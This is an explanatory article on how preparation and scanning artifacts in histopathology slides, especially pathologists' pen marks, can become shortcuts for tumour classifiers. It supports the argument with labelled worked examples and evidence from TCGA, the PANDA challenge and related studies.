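# Slide preparation artifacts as shortcuts in histopathology classifiers: pen marks, frozen sections, tissue folds and blur

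## How a slide is prepared, scanned and classified

Histopathology is the study of disease in solid tissue, using thin, stained slices viewed under a microscope. A pathologist's reading of a slide usually determines whether a patient has cancer and of what kind. Many laboratories now also scan their glass slides, and researchers train neural networks to classify the scans as tumour or normal, by tumour type, or as low or high grade.

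Several people and machines handle a sample before it is scanned. Each of them, and the scanner itself, can leave an artifact, which is a feature of the slide image that was produced by preparation, marking or scanning and was not present in the patient's living tissue. *Deep Learning Models for Digital Pathology* (2019) also uses the term broadly, to cover both changes in the tissue from its living state and changes to the digital image. Virtually every scanned slide has several artifacts, according to *GrandQC*, a 2024 paper on quality control. Many only hide cells, but when an artifact appears more often with one diagnosis than with another, a network can use it to predict the diagnosis and ignore the disease.

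### From the operating theatre to the glass slide

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (2026), a laboratory guide for computer scientists by Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, describes what happens to tissue, such as a breast lump, after a surgeon removes it. The operation itself leaves the first artifacts, because cautery burns the edge of the specimen and instruments crush cells.

Tissue without a blood supply soon starts to break down. To stop this, the laboratory soaks it in formalin, a solution of formaldehyde in water that links proteins to one another and makes the tissue firmer. If this treatment is incomplete, the cells lose their normal shape.

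When the surgeon needs an answer during the operation, a technician uses a faster method, freezing a piece of the lump and slicing it in a cryostat, a refrigerated cutting machine. The result is called a frozen section. Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues note in *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) that freezing leaves artifacts of its own and preserves the cells less well than formalin and wax do.

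In routine processing, a pathologist examines the specimen by eye, measures it and chooses which pieces will go onto slides. The pathologist may also paint the surgical edge with dye to make it recognisable later, and the dye shows on the slide as a coloured rim. This dye on the tissue can be confused with the pen ink added to the glass at the end of the process, because both are called "ink".

Alcohol and xylene then remove the water from the chosen pieces, and paraffin wax replaces it. The technician sets each piece in a block of wax stiff enough to slice. Sponge or paper that held a small biopsy in place can stay in the block and appear beside the tissue in the scan.

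A microtome, a precision slicer, cuts sections 2 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick from the block. The technician floats each section on a water bath and lifts it onto a glass slide. The result is a paraffin section, the standard for routine diagnosis, which papers often call FFPE (formalin-fixed, paraffin-embedded). Sections this thin crease easily, and a fold lays tissue on top of tissue. Teaching material from Oxford University Press lists other preparation faults, including knife marks, water trapped under the section, a pattern of lines like a venetian blind, and stray skin cells picked up from the bath. If a section is too thick, the nuclei overlap and detail disappears.

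The section is still almost transparent at this stage. The usual stain is haematoxylin and eosin, or H&E. Haematoxylin turns the nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the material between cells pink. Staining can come out uneven across a slide, and the University of Basel, in the notes to its slide collection, adds that dye sometimes leaves crystals behind. (Laboratories also differ in the shades they produce, a problem with a large literature of its own.)

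Next, the technician or a machine glues a thin glass or plastic cover over the tissue. Air bubbles can get trapped underneath, and tissue that extends beyond the cover looks dark and blurred in the scan.

Some pathologists then mark regions of interest on the glass with a pen as they examine the slide under the microscope. Unless someone removes the ink before scanning, it appears in the image, as Lucassen, Blokx and Veta point out in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024).

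Most of these artifacts are at worst a nuisance to a pathologist, who can look at another part of the specimen or ask the laboratory to replace the cover or cut a fresh section from the block. Dammak and colleagues stress that an algorithm cannot do this and must work with the image it gets. It may also give no sign of a problem. A model that can only output "tumour" or "normal" will return one of the two even for a patch of solid ink, which *GrandQC* describes as failing silently.

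### The scan

A slide scanner photographs the section through a microscope lens, in squares or long strips, and software joins the pieces into one whole-slide image. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* (2026), a typical scan of a section 3 micrometres thick measures about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, with each pixel about 0.24 micrometres wide. Such a scan has about ten billion pixels and covers a square of glass roughly 2.4 centimetres on a side. The file usually stores the same picture at several resolutions, so a viewer can zoom in and out as on an online map.

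Blur is the best-known scanning artifact. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Preparing Data for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology with Clinical-Grade Performance* that a stronger lens holds a thinner layer in focus, so parts of an uneven section fall outside that layer. The scanner refocuses as it moves, but it works quickly and leaves some patches blurred. A fold made during cutting can therefore also cause blur in the scan, which makes artifacts hard to count separately.

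Joining the pieces can also leave visible seams. An oversized section may extend beyond the edge of the image. The College of American Pathologists' *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging* treats this fault as serious because nothing in the scan shows that tissue is missing.

### How a classifier reads the scan

An image of ten billion pixels is too large for an ordinary network to process at once, and much of it is bare glass. The first step is tissue detection, which separates tissue from background. One common method measures the saturation (strength of colour) of each pixel in a small copy of the slide image, because glass is nearly colourless and stained tissue is pink or purple. A standard procedure called Otsu's method then picks the cut-off that best divides that slide's pixels into two groups, and the software keeps the more saturated group.

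This method can fail on marker ink, which is very colourful. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) describes slides with thick ink on which the method kept the ink and discarded ordinary tissue, presumably because the ink had raised the cut-off. The method also tends to discard fat along with the glass, because fat is mostly clear space under the microscope. Newer tools use a neural network to detect tissue, and some, like the one that Lucassen and colleagues built, outline pen marks as a separate class so that later steps can exclude them. A pipeline with a tissue detector may still leave ink in the images.

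The software next cuts the slide image into small squares called tiles or patches. It keeps a tile if enough of its area, such as half, counts as tissue. Tile size varies with the task. At full resolution, a slide of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels yields about 9,500 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 200,000 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, before the software discards the empty ones.

Each tile then passes through a feature extractor, a network already trained on many other images that turns the tile into a list of numbers called features. Today this is often a pathology foundation model, trained on a great many slides without diagnostic labels and reused by other groups for their own tasks. UNI, one such model, produces 1,024 numbers for each tile. Tiles that look alike get similar numbers, whatever makes them look alike. This step does not separate tissue from artifact, so a tile full of ink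 or blur also gets a list of features.

The next step depends on the labels. In the most laborious method, a pathologist outlines the tumour on each slide, and each tile is labelled by whether it lies inside or outside the outline. This is slow and expensive. A label for the whole slide is much cheaper because the pathology report already contains one.

A crude way to use a slide label is to copy it onto every tile. Dammak and colleagues advise against this because a slide with cancer can also contain a lot of normal tissue, and those normal tiles would be labeled as cancer during training. The usual alternative is multiple instance learning, which treats the slide as a bag of tiles and labels only the bag. The network combines the tiles into a single prediction for the slide, and training compares that prediction with the slide's label. Thaeter and colleagues try several ways of combining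 the tiles. The simplest averages the predictions for the separate tiles. Another uses attention, a weighted sum of the tile features in which the network learns how much weight to give each tile.

A slide label is convenient, but it doesn't outline the tumour, so it gives less control over which tiles the network learns from. If the label is "cancer", training adjusts the network to move its answer for the slide towards "cancer", and any tile can contribute to that change. This includes tiles of tumour cells, but also tiles that are blurred or marked with blue ink, if such tiles appear more often on cancer slides than on benign ones.

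Tile-level labels give only partial protection against shortcuts. When the tumour and normal tiles come from the same slides, a trait of the whole slide, such as frozen preparation, is present in both groups, so a classifier cannot use it to tell them apart. It can still use ink next to the tumour, and if the two groups of tiles come from different slides, it can use whole-slide traits as well.

### Test scores, a public archive, and the idea of a shortcut

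Researchers test a classifier on slides that they kept out of training. They may report accuracy, the share of slides it gets right, and very often they report the AUC ("area under the curve"). A classifier usually gives each slide a score, higher for more suspicious, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive slide scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two cancer slides score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign slides score 0.6 and 0.1. The cancer slide scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one cancer slide and one benign slide, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

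The AUC calculation uses only the scores and the labels. A model that ranked slides by their nuclei could therefore get the same AUC as one that ranked them by their ink, as long as the test slides had ink in the same places as the training slides. They often do, because researchers usually set aside part of one collection for testing.

For a large share of this research, that collection is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute started it in 2006 to chart the molecular make-up of tumours. The programme covered more than 20,000 samples of cancer and matching normal tissue from 33 types of cancer, and anyone may use the data. The slides are in a sense a by-product, but they have become a standard training set for pathology networks. *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using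 artificial intelligence* (2020) started with 30,072 of them and kept 29,120 after removing those of poor quality. Of these, 17,425 were frozen sections, 11,579 were permanent sections and 116 had no preparation specified. The pen marks were not removed.

Many hospitals contributed slides to TCGA, and details of how each one handled them are not always available. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* used four TCGA collections and states that its researchers did not know how the samples were prepared or which scanners made the images.

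A network can easily learn a shortcut from an archive like this. A shortcut is, roughly, a feature that predicts the label in the training slides but not elsewhere. Some artifacts are more likely than others to become shortcuts. Lucassen and colleagues observe that air bubbles and dust occur at random locations, whereas most pen marks are close to tissue that matters for the diagnosis.

*Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* (2026) used models to recognise a nerve tumour that is part neurofibroma and part schwannoma. The paper reports that pen marks remained in the images of these hybrid tumours because the cropping around the tissue was incomplete, and it warns that models may exploit such technical artifacts. If the other tumours in the training set had no pen marks, a network could do well in training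 by classifying every image with ink as hybrid. It would then miss hybrid tumours on slides without ink.

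## Shortcut, noise or diagnostic sign: what an artifact can be to a classifier

A network could use the pen marks left in images of hybrid nerve tumours as a shortcut, but their presence doesn't show that any network did. An artifact is a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training slides, it survives preprocessing, the model uses it, and the correlation doesn't hold on the slides the model is intended for.

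These conditions draw on two general accounts of shortcuts, neither of them about pathology. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on test data from the same source as the training data, but badly on data that differ systematically. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it connects the label with a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

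### What each condition rules out

An artifact that appears equally often on tumour and benign slides, as dust mostly does, has no association with the label and can't become a shortcut. The association can be indirect, though. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, recognising the hospital was enough to make reasonably good predictions. The network performed surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new hospitals.

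Some associations arise by chance in a small training set. If ink is on most of the tumour slides used for training but not on the tumour slides held back for testing, a model that learned to rely on ink will do badly on the test, and its developers will notice. Geirhos and colleagues call this overfitting. A shortcut is harder to notice because the held-back slides contain the same association.

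The origin of the association also matters. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when someone selects the data. Ink near tumours seems to be the first kind, since pathologists tend to mark what interests them, and a random sample of archived slides would still show it. If a researcher took every tumour slide from a hospital that freezes its tissue and every benign slide from one that embeds it in wax, the selection would create a link between freezing and cancer that better sampling would remove.

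Preprocessing can remove an artifact before it affects the classifier. For example, ink on bare glass disappears if the tissue detector discards that area. The design of the network can also prevent a shortcut. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the positions no longer matched the labels. The design of a convolutional network, the type commonly used for images, would have prevented this shortcut. Similarly, a multiple instance model that simply averages its tiles can't learn to use their positions on the glass, because it has no record of them.

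An artifact can reach the network without affecting its decisions. Recognising the shapes would also have solved the star-and-moon task, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules would pass a test with more images of the same kind.

The requirement that the association fails is the most open to dispute. Suppose the pathologists at some hospital circled every tumour before scanning. A model that relied on the circles would always be right there, but it would be pointless because a pathologist would already have made the diagnosis. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would count this as a shortcut even though it never failed, since ink is irrelevant to whether tissue is cancerous and the paper's definition expressly allows for perfect spurious correlations. If failure is part of the definition, whether the circles are a shortcut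 depends on where the hospital means to use the model. A model meant to aid diagnosis has to work on slides that nobody has marked yet, where the association is gone.

People can disagree for a long time about which features are relevant, so it is more practical to call an association a shortcut only if it fails in the intended setting. Anyone with slides from that setting can check whether it does.

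### Artifacts that only do damage

Blur that affects tumour and benign slides equally is a nuisance artifact. It contains no information about the diagnosis, but it can hide the nuclei that a model uses to classify a slide. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of sharp slides in each class and labels every blurred slide benign. In a test set of 500 tumour and 500 benign slides, with 10% of each blurred, it detects 405 tumours, compared with 450 if no slides were blurred. It correctly classifies 455 benign slides, up from 450. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%.

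Plain accuracy can hide such a loss if one class is much larger than the other. With 500 tumour slides and 9,500 benign ones, the same blur would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5%, even though the model would miss 95 tumours instead of 50. Accuracy rises because tumours are rare (a model that called every slide benign would score 95%). Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the model's accuracy on tumour slides and its accuracy on benign slides. It falls from 90% to 86% in both test sets. So a nuisance artifact doesn't inflate a score that gives both classes equal weight, except by chance in a small sample.

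Removing an artifact from the slides can show whether it is a nuisance or a shortcut. If it is a nuisance, the model's score should improve or stay the same. If it is a shortcut, the score should fall on slides from the training archive, because the model loses a cue that worked there. Researchers can also add artifacts to clean images and measure the damage, as in a stress test on prostate slides. Thick ink may be both a nuisance and a shortcut, since it covers the tissue beneath it and predicts the label.

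### A worked example with ink

Suppose a researcher collects 500 tumour slides and 500 benign slides, with ink on 150 (30%) of the tumour slides and 15 (3%) of the benign ones. These numbers are invented.

The rule "ink means tumour, no ink means benign" is right for 150 of the 165 inked slides, or 91%. Across all 1,000 slides its accuracy is only 63.5%, because it wrongly classifies the 350 tumour slides without ink as benign. It gets 150 tumour slides and 485 benign slides right.

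The AUC is calculated over 250,000 pairs of one tumour slide and one benign slide. The rule can give only two scores, so many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half a win. The tumour slide scores higher in 72,750 pairs (150 × 485) and ties in 172,000. The wins plus half the ties make 158,750, and dividing by 250,000 gives an AUC of 0.635. This equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does for a rule with only two scores.

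That number also limits how much of a model's performance the ink can explain. If a model had an AUC of 0.95 on these slides, the presence of ink alone could not account for it, and the model must also have used something else.

A real model would probably use both the ink and the tissue. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) study this kind of cue, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. They point out that such artifacts almost always appear alongside valid signs of the class, and so influence a model much less than a trigger planted in the data to override those signs.

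Suppose a model uses both ink and tissue, calling every inked slide a tumour and judging the rest by their tissue, with 80% accuracy for both classes. The table compares this model and the rule that uses only ink across three settings: slides like those in training, a hospital that scans slides before anyone marks them, and a hospital where pathologists mostly mark harmless lesions to show to students.

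| Ink on the test slides | Ink rule: accuracy | Ink rule: AUC | Ink plus tissue: accuracy | Tissue alone: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of tumour, 3% of benign | 63.5% | 0.635 | 81.8% | 80% |
| None | 50% | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 3% of tumour, 30% of benign | 36.5% | 0.365 | 68.3% | 80% |

Without ink, the bare rule classifies every slide as benign and misses all 500 tumours. The mixed model loses only 1.8 percentage points, which its developers could easily attribute to ordinary differences between hospitals, but it now misses 100 tumours instead of 70. When the ink moves to benign slides, the mixed model wrongly classifies all 150 inked slides as tumours, however normal the tissue looks.

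The example favours the mixed model in one way by assuming that it classifies tissue as well as a model trained without ink. In real training, the network could identify some of the tumours from ink alone, so it might learn less from their cells.

The ink can also become less reliable even if pathologists mark their slides the same way. In a clinic where only 100 slides in 1,000 show a tumour, pathologists with the same habits would ink 30 tumour slides and 27 benign ones. "Ink means tumour" would then be right for 53% of inked slides instead of 91%. The AUC would stay at 0.635 because it doesn't depend on how common tumours are.

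### Artifacts that pathologists rely on

Ink is easy to categorize because nobody thinks it is part of the disease. Some artifacts are harder to categorize because pathologists use them to make a diagnosis.

Oligodendroglioma is a brain tumour whose cells often look like fried eggs, with a round nucleus inside a clear ring. This ring, called a perinuclear halo, is an artifact. Wesseling, van den Bent and Perry (2015), in *Oligodendroglioma*, explain that formalin fixation produces it and that frozen sections and rapidly fixed specimens typically lack it. UC Davis Health's *Resident Program* attributes it more specifically to delayed fixation. In UPMC's *Case 497*, a smear made during the operation showed small round nuclei and a "chicken wire" network of blood vessels, but the report first mentions the halo when it describes the permanent sections.

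At least one research group made the halo a formal criterion. For *Prognostic Implication of Histological Oligodendroglial Tumor Component*, four pathologists reviewed 111 malignant gliomas, the family of brain tumours that includes oligodendroglioma. They recorded an oligodendroglial component only if at least five tumour cells in a high-power field had an obvious halo. Round nuclei without a halo didn't count. If a network learned from those labels, it would be odd to call the halo a shortcut, because the halo is part of the label's definition.

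If a hospital ran that network on frozen sections during surgery, most of the halos would be missing, and if the network depended on them, it would miss oligodendrogliomas. The halos would then be a shortcut, even though they are a diagnostic sign for the same network on ordinary paraffin sections.

The halo can mislead on paraffin sections too. Wesseling and colleagues list several other brain tumours that can have a fried-egg look, including clear cell ependymoma and neurocytoma. *Diagnostic Pitfalls of Oligodendroglioma-like Morphology* found a halo or clearing around the nucleus in 18 of 23 tumours that were not oligodendrogliomas. All 23 resembled oligodendroglioma in some way, so the figure doesn't measure how common halos are in other brain tumours generally. But a model trained without these look-alikes could misclassify them. Pathologists can guard against this error with genetic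 tests. UC Davis Health notes that the World Health Organization's 2016 classification made the diagnosis of oligodendroglioma depend on a mutation in an IDH gene together with the loss of two chromosome arms, 1p and 19q. An image classifier has only the slide. Its training labels may also be inconsistent if they come from an archive with diagnoses from before and after 2016, because the halo may have helped to decide some labels while others rest on genetic tests.

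Retraction clefts are harder still, because nobody is sure that they are artifacts. They are empty spaces between a nest or gland of tumour cells and the surrounding connective tissue, as if the tumour had pulled away. In the prostate they support a diagnosis of cancer. Limani, Lež and Krušlin (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship between E-Cadherin and β-Catenin Cell Adhesion Proteins*, examined 53 prostates with cancer. In 28 of them, at least half of the cancerous glands had a cleft around more than half of their edge. Of the 53 samples of neighbouring non-cancerous tissue, 32 had no clefts or only short ones. The comparison is good because both tissues came from the same prostates, but the researchers deliberately included many low-grade cancers, in which clefts are more common, so the contrast may be smaller in an ordinary series of patients. The researchers describe the origin of the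 clefts as unknown.

In basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the cleft around the tumour may not be an artifact. Pathologists used to attribute it to fixation and dehydration. *Basal Cell Carcinoma Cleft* (Niculet, Radaschin and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that used confocal microscopy, which can image skin while it is still on the patient, and found dark spaces around tumours before they were removed. The paper's own measurements of 244 tumours, with clefts from 5.5 to 511 micrometres wide, come from processed slides, so they can't show whether the cleft exists before processing. If the earlier studies are right, a model that uses the cleft is using a real sign of the disease, though processing could still widen it.

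Breast cancer is the clearest warning, because the link between clefts and outcome has not held everywhere. Studies from two American centres connected extensive clefts with spread to the lymph nodes and a poor prognosis. *EVG-Based Periarterial/Perivenous Invasion (periA/V) as a High-Sensitivity Surrogate Marker* included clefts in its analysis of node spread because of this reported link, while noting that they can mimic real lymphatic spaces. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Prognostic Value of Retraction Clefts in Chinese Invasive Breast Cancer Patients*, found no convincing association with node spread or prognosis in 541 tumours from one hospital in central China.

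Clefts were much rarer in that hospital. Huang and colleagues found them in 15.5% of tumours, compared with 55.7% of needle biopsies and 64.8% of surgical specimens in the American work, 52.8% of tumours in a Japanese study and 92% in a Croatian one. Some of the gap could come from how clefts were counted, since Huang and colleagues ignored those that affected fewer than 5% of the tumour nests. They looked for a cause in their laboratory's processing and did not find one. A model that learned in Pennsylvania to predict node spread from clefts could therefore fail in central China. Using clefts in the prostate to recognise cancer, which is a different label, might still be sensible.

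These cases support Anders and colleagues' remark that whether a feature is a false cue or a harmless one often depends on expert knowledge and on how people expect the model to behave. Geirhos and colleagues similarly write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Pathologists have to judge how much diagnostic value a halo or a cleft has, but whether it keeps that value in another laboratory has to be measured.

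### From readable to used

Diagnostic models do not necessarily rely on artifacts that are frequent, correlate with the diagnosis or the hospital, and are decodable, meaning that a researcher can train a network to read them from the image. People commonly argue from these three properties that the models do rely on them.

How common an artifact is has little bearing on whether a classifier can use it as a shortcut. If every slide has a fold, the presence of a fold can't separate tumour from benign. In the invented ink example, only 16.5% of the slides had ink, but the ink was useful to a classifier because few of those slides were benign.

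An artifact that correlates with the diagnosis is more serious than one that correlates with the hospital, because it directly satisfies one of the four conditions. An artifact that correlates with the hospital satisfies that condition only if the hospitals supply different mixtures of diagnoses. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 slides, and one of them leaves a recognisable trace on all its slides. If each sends 250 tumour slides and 250 benign ones, knowing the hospital doesn't help a model predict the diagnosis. If the first sends 400 tumour slides and 100 benign ones, and the second sends the reverse, a model can classify 80% of the slides correctly just by recognising the hospital.

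There is direct evidence for the decoding premise. In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) collected one melanoma slide from each of 427 patients at five German institutes. They trained separate networks to predict when a slide was made, where it came from, which scanner produced the image and how old the patient was. All the networks used ResNet50, a standard image-recognition design. The researchers usually trained on 80% of the slides and tested on the rest, rotating the test slides when there were too few. They averaged the predictions for all the tiles of a slide and repeated each experiment five times. They kept the training short so that the networks would pick up only prominent differences.

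The scanner test was the best controlled. The team scanned the same 54 slides from one institute on two machines, so the tissue and its preparation were identical, and adjusted the images to the same resolution. The network still identified the scanner with 100% balanced accuracy.

The network identified which of four institutes a slide came from with a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, where guessing would average 25%. Schmitt and colleagues left out the fifth institute because it had used another scanner, which could have revealed the slides' origin. They conclude that the differences between institutes most likely arose in slide preparation. That is plausible, but the institutes also have different patients, and the experiment can't show which preparation step mattered. The network may have relied largely on the colour of the stain.

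The results for preparation date were harder to interpret. Across five comparisons of slides made two years apart at the same institute, balanced accuracy ranged from 56.1% to 83.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that a laboratory's methods change abruptly, for example when it adopts a new staining protocol, so some pairs of years differ much more than others. The age test, which compared patients up to 48 with those over 78, reached 87.5%. Skin changes with age, so age is not an artifact, but it could also mislead a diagnostic model if one class of patients were much older.

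This is good evidence that slides contain readable traces of their history, but not that diagnostic models use them. Every slide showed melanoma, so the networks had no diagnosis to learn. Schmitt and colleagues did not test a diagnostic model and claim only that such variables could distort one. They also acknowledge that they have "no proof" of what their networks learned, so a network trained to recognise the scanner or the year might have relied on something else that happened to differ between the groups.

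A cancer classifier might not use information that another network can decode, because training rewards the two networks for different things. A network trained to name the scanner is rewarded for finding any trace of it, while a network trained to recognise cancer benefits from such a trace only if it improves the cancer predictions. Suppose a simple model receives two numbers for each slide, one for the size of the nuclei and one for the amount of ink, and computes its score as twice the first plus zero times the second. The amount of ink can be decoded perfectly from the model's input, but changing it would not change the score.

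Still, the premises give grounds for suspicion. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reviews research on why models take shortcuts so often. Training tends to favour features that are easier to learn, and a model is more likely to rely on an artifact if the relevant features are noisier than it is. A blue line is easier to recognise than a subtle change in the nuclei. If the line also correlates with the diagnosis, a developer should expect a shortcut and check for it. Schmitt and colleagues recommend balancing known variables between the classes before training, so that a network gains nothing by separating slides by those variables, but they add that nobody can do this for every variable.

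Decoding is more useful as evidence that a model doesn't rely on an artifact than as evidence that it does. A classifier can't use ink if the features it receives contain no trace of it, so if a thorough attempt to decode ink from those features does no better than chance, that counts against reliance on ink. If the attempt succeeds, the classifier may or may not use the ink. Finding out requires examining the diagnostic model itself, either with attention or relevance maps or by changing the artifact while leaving the tissue alone and checking whether the predictions change.

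## Pathologists' ink as a record of the diagnosis

Pen marks are an obvious candidate for a shortcut because a pathologist usually marks the glass during or after the examination, and puts the ink where the finding is. An air bubble, by contrast, gets under the coverslip before anyone has examined the tissue, so its position can't depend on what the pathologist finds.

### Why pathologists write on the glass

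One routine reason pathologists draw a line around the cancer is to show the laboratory which part of the section to use in molecular testing for mutations, as Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Overcoming an annotation hurdle*.

Other marks are notes. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) mentions notes giving the number of lymph nodes on the slide, the number that contain cancer, and parts of the TNM stage, a code for the size and spread of a tumour. It also reports case numbers, tumour sizes, hospital names, and labels for cancerous and healthy tissue on TCGA slides. A note such as "2/14" beside a group of lymph nodes shows that the cancer has reached two of the 14.

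Some marks are less informative. Case numbers and marks showing the specimen's orientation have no bearing on the diagnosis. A hospital's name can help a classifier only indirectly, as any other trace of the hospital can.

Marks also vary in appearance. In *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning*, Maleki, Afshari and colleagues (2020) describe letters, circles, arrows and dots in many colours, some nearly transparent, beside the tissue or across it. Software has the most trouble with red and pink ink because it resembles stained tissue. They add that pathologists tend to draw over less important tissue to point at something more important, so the ink often lies next to the finding.

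Most slide classifiers use tiles too small to contain a legible letter from the handwritten notes. At 0.24 micrometres per pixel, a tile of 224 by 224 pixels covers a square about 54 micrometres wide. If a pen stroke is half a millimetre wide, about nine tiles fit across it, so many tiles contain only blue ink. The network can still learn that slides with blue tiles tend to have a certain label. With larger tiles or lower magnification, a single tile can include both the edge of a tumour and the line drawn around it.

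### How common pen marks are

Clusmann and colleagues checked 3,795 slides from nine of TCGA's cancer collections by eye. On average, 11.6% had pen marks, but the share ranged from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Maleki and colleagues had earlier put the figure for TCGA at about 12%, but they don't explain how they counted, so their estimate supports the newer one less than the close match suggests.

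TCGA may also understate how often pathologists use pens. It is a research archive, and Clusmann and colleagues point out that someone may have wiped the glass or cropped the images before uploading them. They therefore asked five German pathology institutions to screen at least 100 randomly selected cases each from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of the slides had pen marks, and 30.1% of the cases had at least one marked slide. The second figure is higher because a case can have several slides. It is the one to use for a model that makes one prediction per patient from all of that patient's slides. (The paper's discussion speaks of "around 25%" of slides, which is more than either of its own slide counts.)

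Of the marked German slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had a marked region of tissue. At least 11% must have had both.

Lucassen and colleagues found pen marks on 36 of their 200 skin slides from Utrecht (18%). They had deliberately added slides with artifacts to the collection, so this share doesn't measure how often pathologists there mark slides, even though it is similar to the German figure.

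Differences in marking rates between cancer types could give a network a cue. Suppose a researcher trained a network to tell prostate cancer from ovarian cancer, using equal numbers of TCGA slides marked at these rates. The rule "ink means prostate" would be right for 97% of the inked slides and would have an AUC of 0.66 without using any information from the tissue. A network can easily tell those two organs apart without ink, but the same would apply to harder pairs of classes if they came from collections with different marking habits.

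Clusmann and colleagues did not compare tumour slides with benign ones, so their counts don't measure how well ink predicts cancer within one collection. Projects that have used the ink on purpose provide better evidence of this.

### Pen outlines as training labels

Pathologists have already drawn, in pen on the glass, many of the outlines that tile-level labels require. Schüffler and colleagues wrote software that finds the pen lines in a scan, fills in the area they enclose and saves it as a digital annotation. They tested it on 319 marked slides and report a Dice score of 0.942 (twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1). Precision, the share of the filled-in area that was correct, was 0.955, and recall, the share of the correct area that the software found, was 0.943. Handwriting on the slides had little effect on the software's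 performance. It processed the whole set in 15 minutes, or about 3 seconds per slide, compared with 5 hours for drawing the annotations by hand.

These scores measure how well the software recovered the pen outlines, not how closely the outlines followed the edge of the tumour. A line drawn for molecular testing may not need to follow the edge very closely. But even a rough outline shows where a pathologist found the tumour, and software can extract it in seconds.

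Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues had already trained a large system on labels made from ink in *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They used needle biopsies from a Swedish study of men aged 50 to 69. One pathologist graded all the cores, the thin cylinders of tissue the needle removes, and marked the cancerous parts with a pen. Software then located the tissue and the ink, and labelled the tissue next to each mark as cancer. The researchers cut the scans into about 5.1 million patches and trained one group of networks to separate benign patches from malignant ones and another to grade the cancer. On 1,631 cores from men excluded from training, the system detected cancer with an AUC of 0.997.

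In the invented example with ink on 30% of tumour slides and 3% of benign ones, ink alone could produce an AUC of only 0.635. Here it could produce an AUC of 1, in the test set as well as in training, if the pathologist marked every core that contained cancer and no others. The length of the marks would also give the length of the cancer, which was another of the system's tasks. An AUC of 0.997 on these slides therefore doesn't rule out that the networks used ink.

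There are good reasons to doubt that they did. The software treated ink and tissue as separate regions, and if it kept the ink out of the patches, the networks never received any. However, each patch was about 540 micrometres wide, so one that extended past the edge of a core might have included part of a line. The grading results are more reassuring, because an outline shows where the cancer is but not how aggressive it is. For cores with cancer, the system's grades agreed with the pathologist's at a kappa of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Outlines alone can't explain that figure, so the networks must have learned a good deal from the tissue.

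### Trained classifiers and real ink

Direct evidence that trained slide classifiers rely on real pen marks seems scarce. Some papers, such as the one on hybrid nerve tumours, warn about leftover ink without testing whether it matters.

Prostate biopsies are a sensible place to look, since ink and diagnosis were closely linked in the Swedish slides. In 2020, the Karolinska Institute, where several of Ström's team worked, joined Radboud University Medical Center and others in running PANDA, a public competition to grade prostate biopsies by computer. According to *PANDA challenge*, an account by one of the organisers, the organisers released all the training data from two major earlier studies. The Swedish study was very probably one of them. Radboud's label maps mark individual glands, while Karolinska's separate only benign from cancerous areas, as maps made from pen outlines would.

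靳 (2020) reproduces the competition's data description in a Chinese-language blog post, *前列腺癌分级评估(PANDA)挑战*, according to which some training images have stray pen marks but the test slides have none. A model that relied on ink would lose that cue in the test, so ink can't explain a high test score. 靳 says many entrants had reached a kappa above 0.9 by June 2020, presumably on the competition's public ranking.

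That result shows that a network can grade these biopsies well without ink, but other networks trained on the marked images may still have relied on it. Comparing a model's scores on the training and test slides wouldn't show whether it did, because the two sets differ in label quality as well as ink. Several pathologists graded all the final test slides, which the organisers considered unfeasible for the training slides.

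Later researchers who used PANDA often had to work without the clean test slides. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) split the 10,616 training slides into training, validation and test sets because the official test slides weren't public. Stray ink could therefore appear in both the training and test sets.

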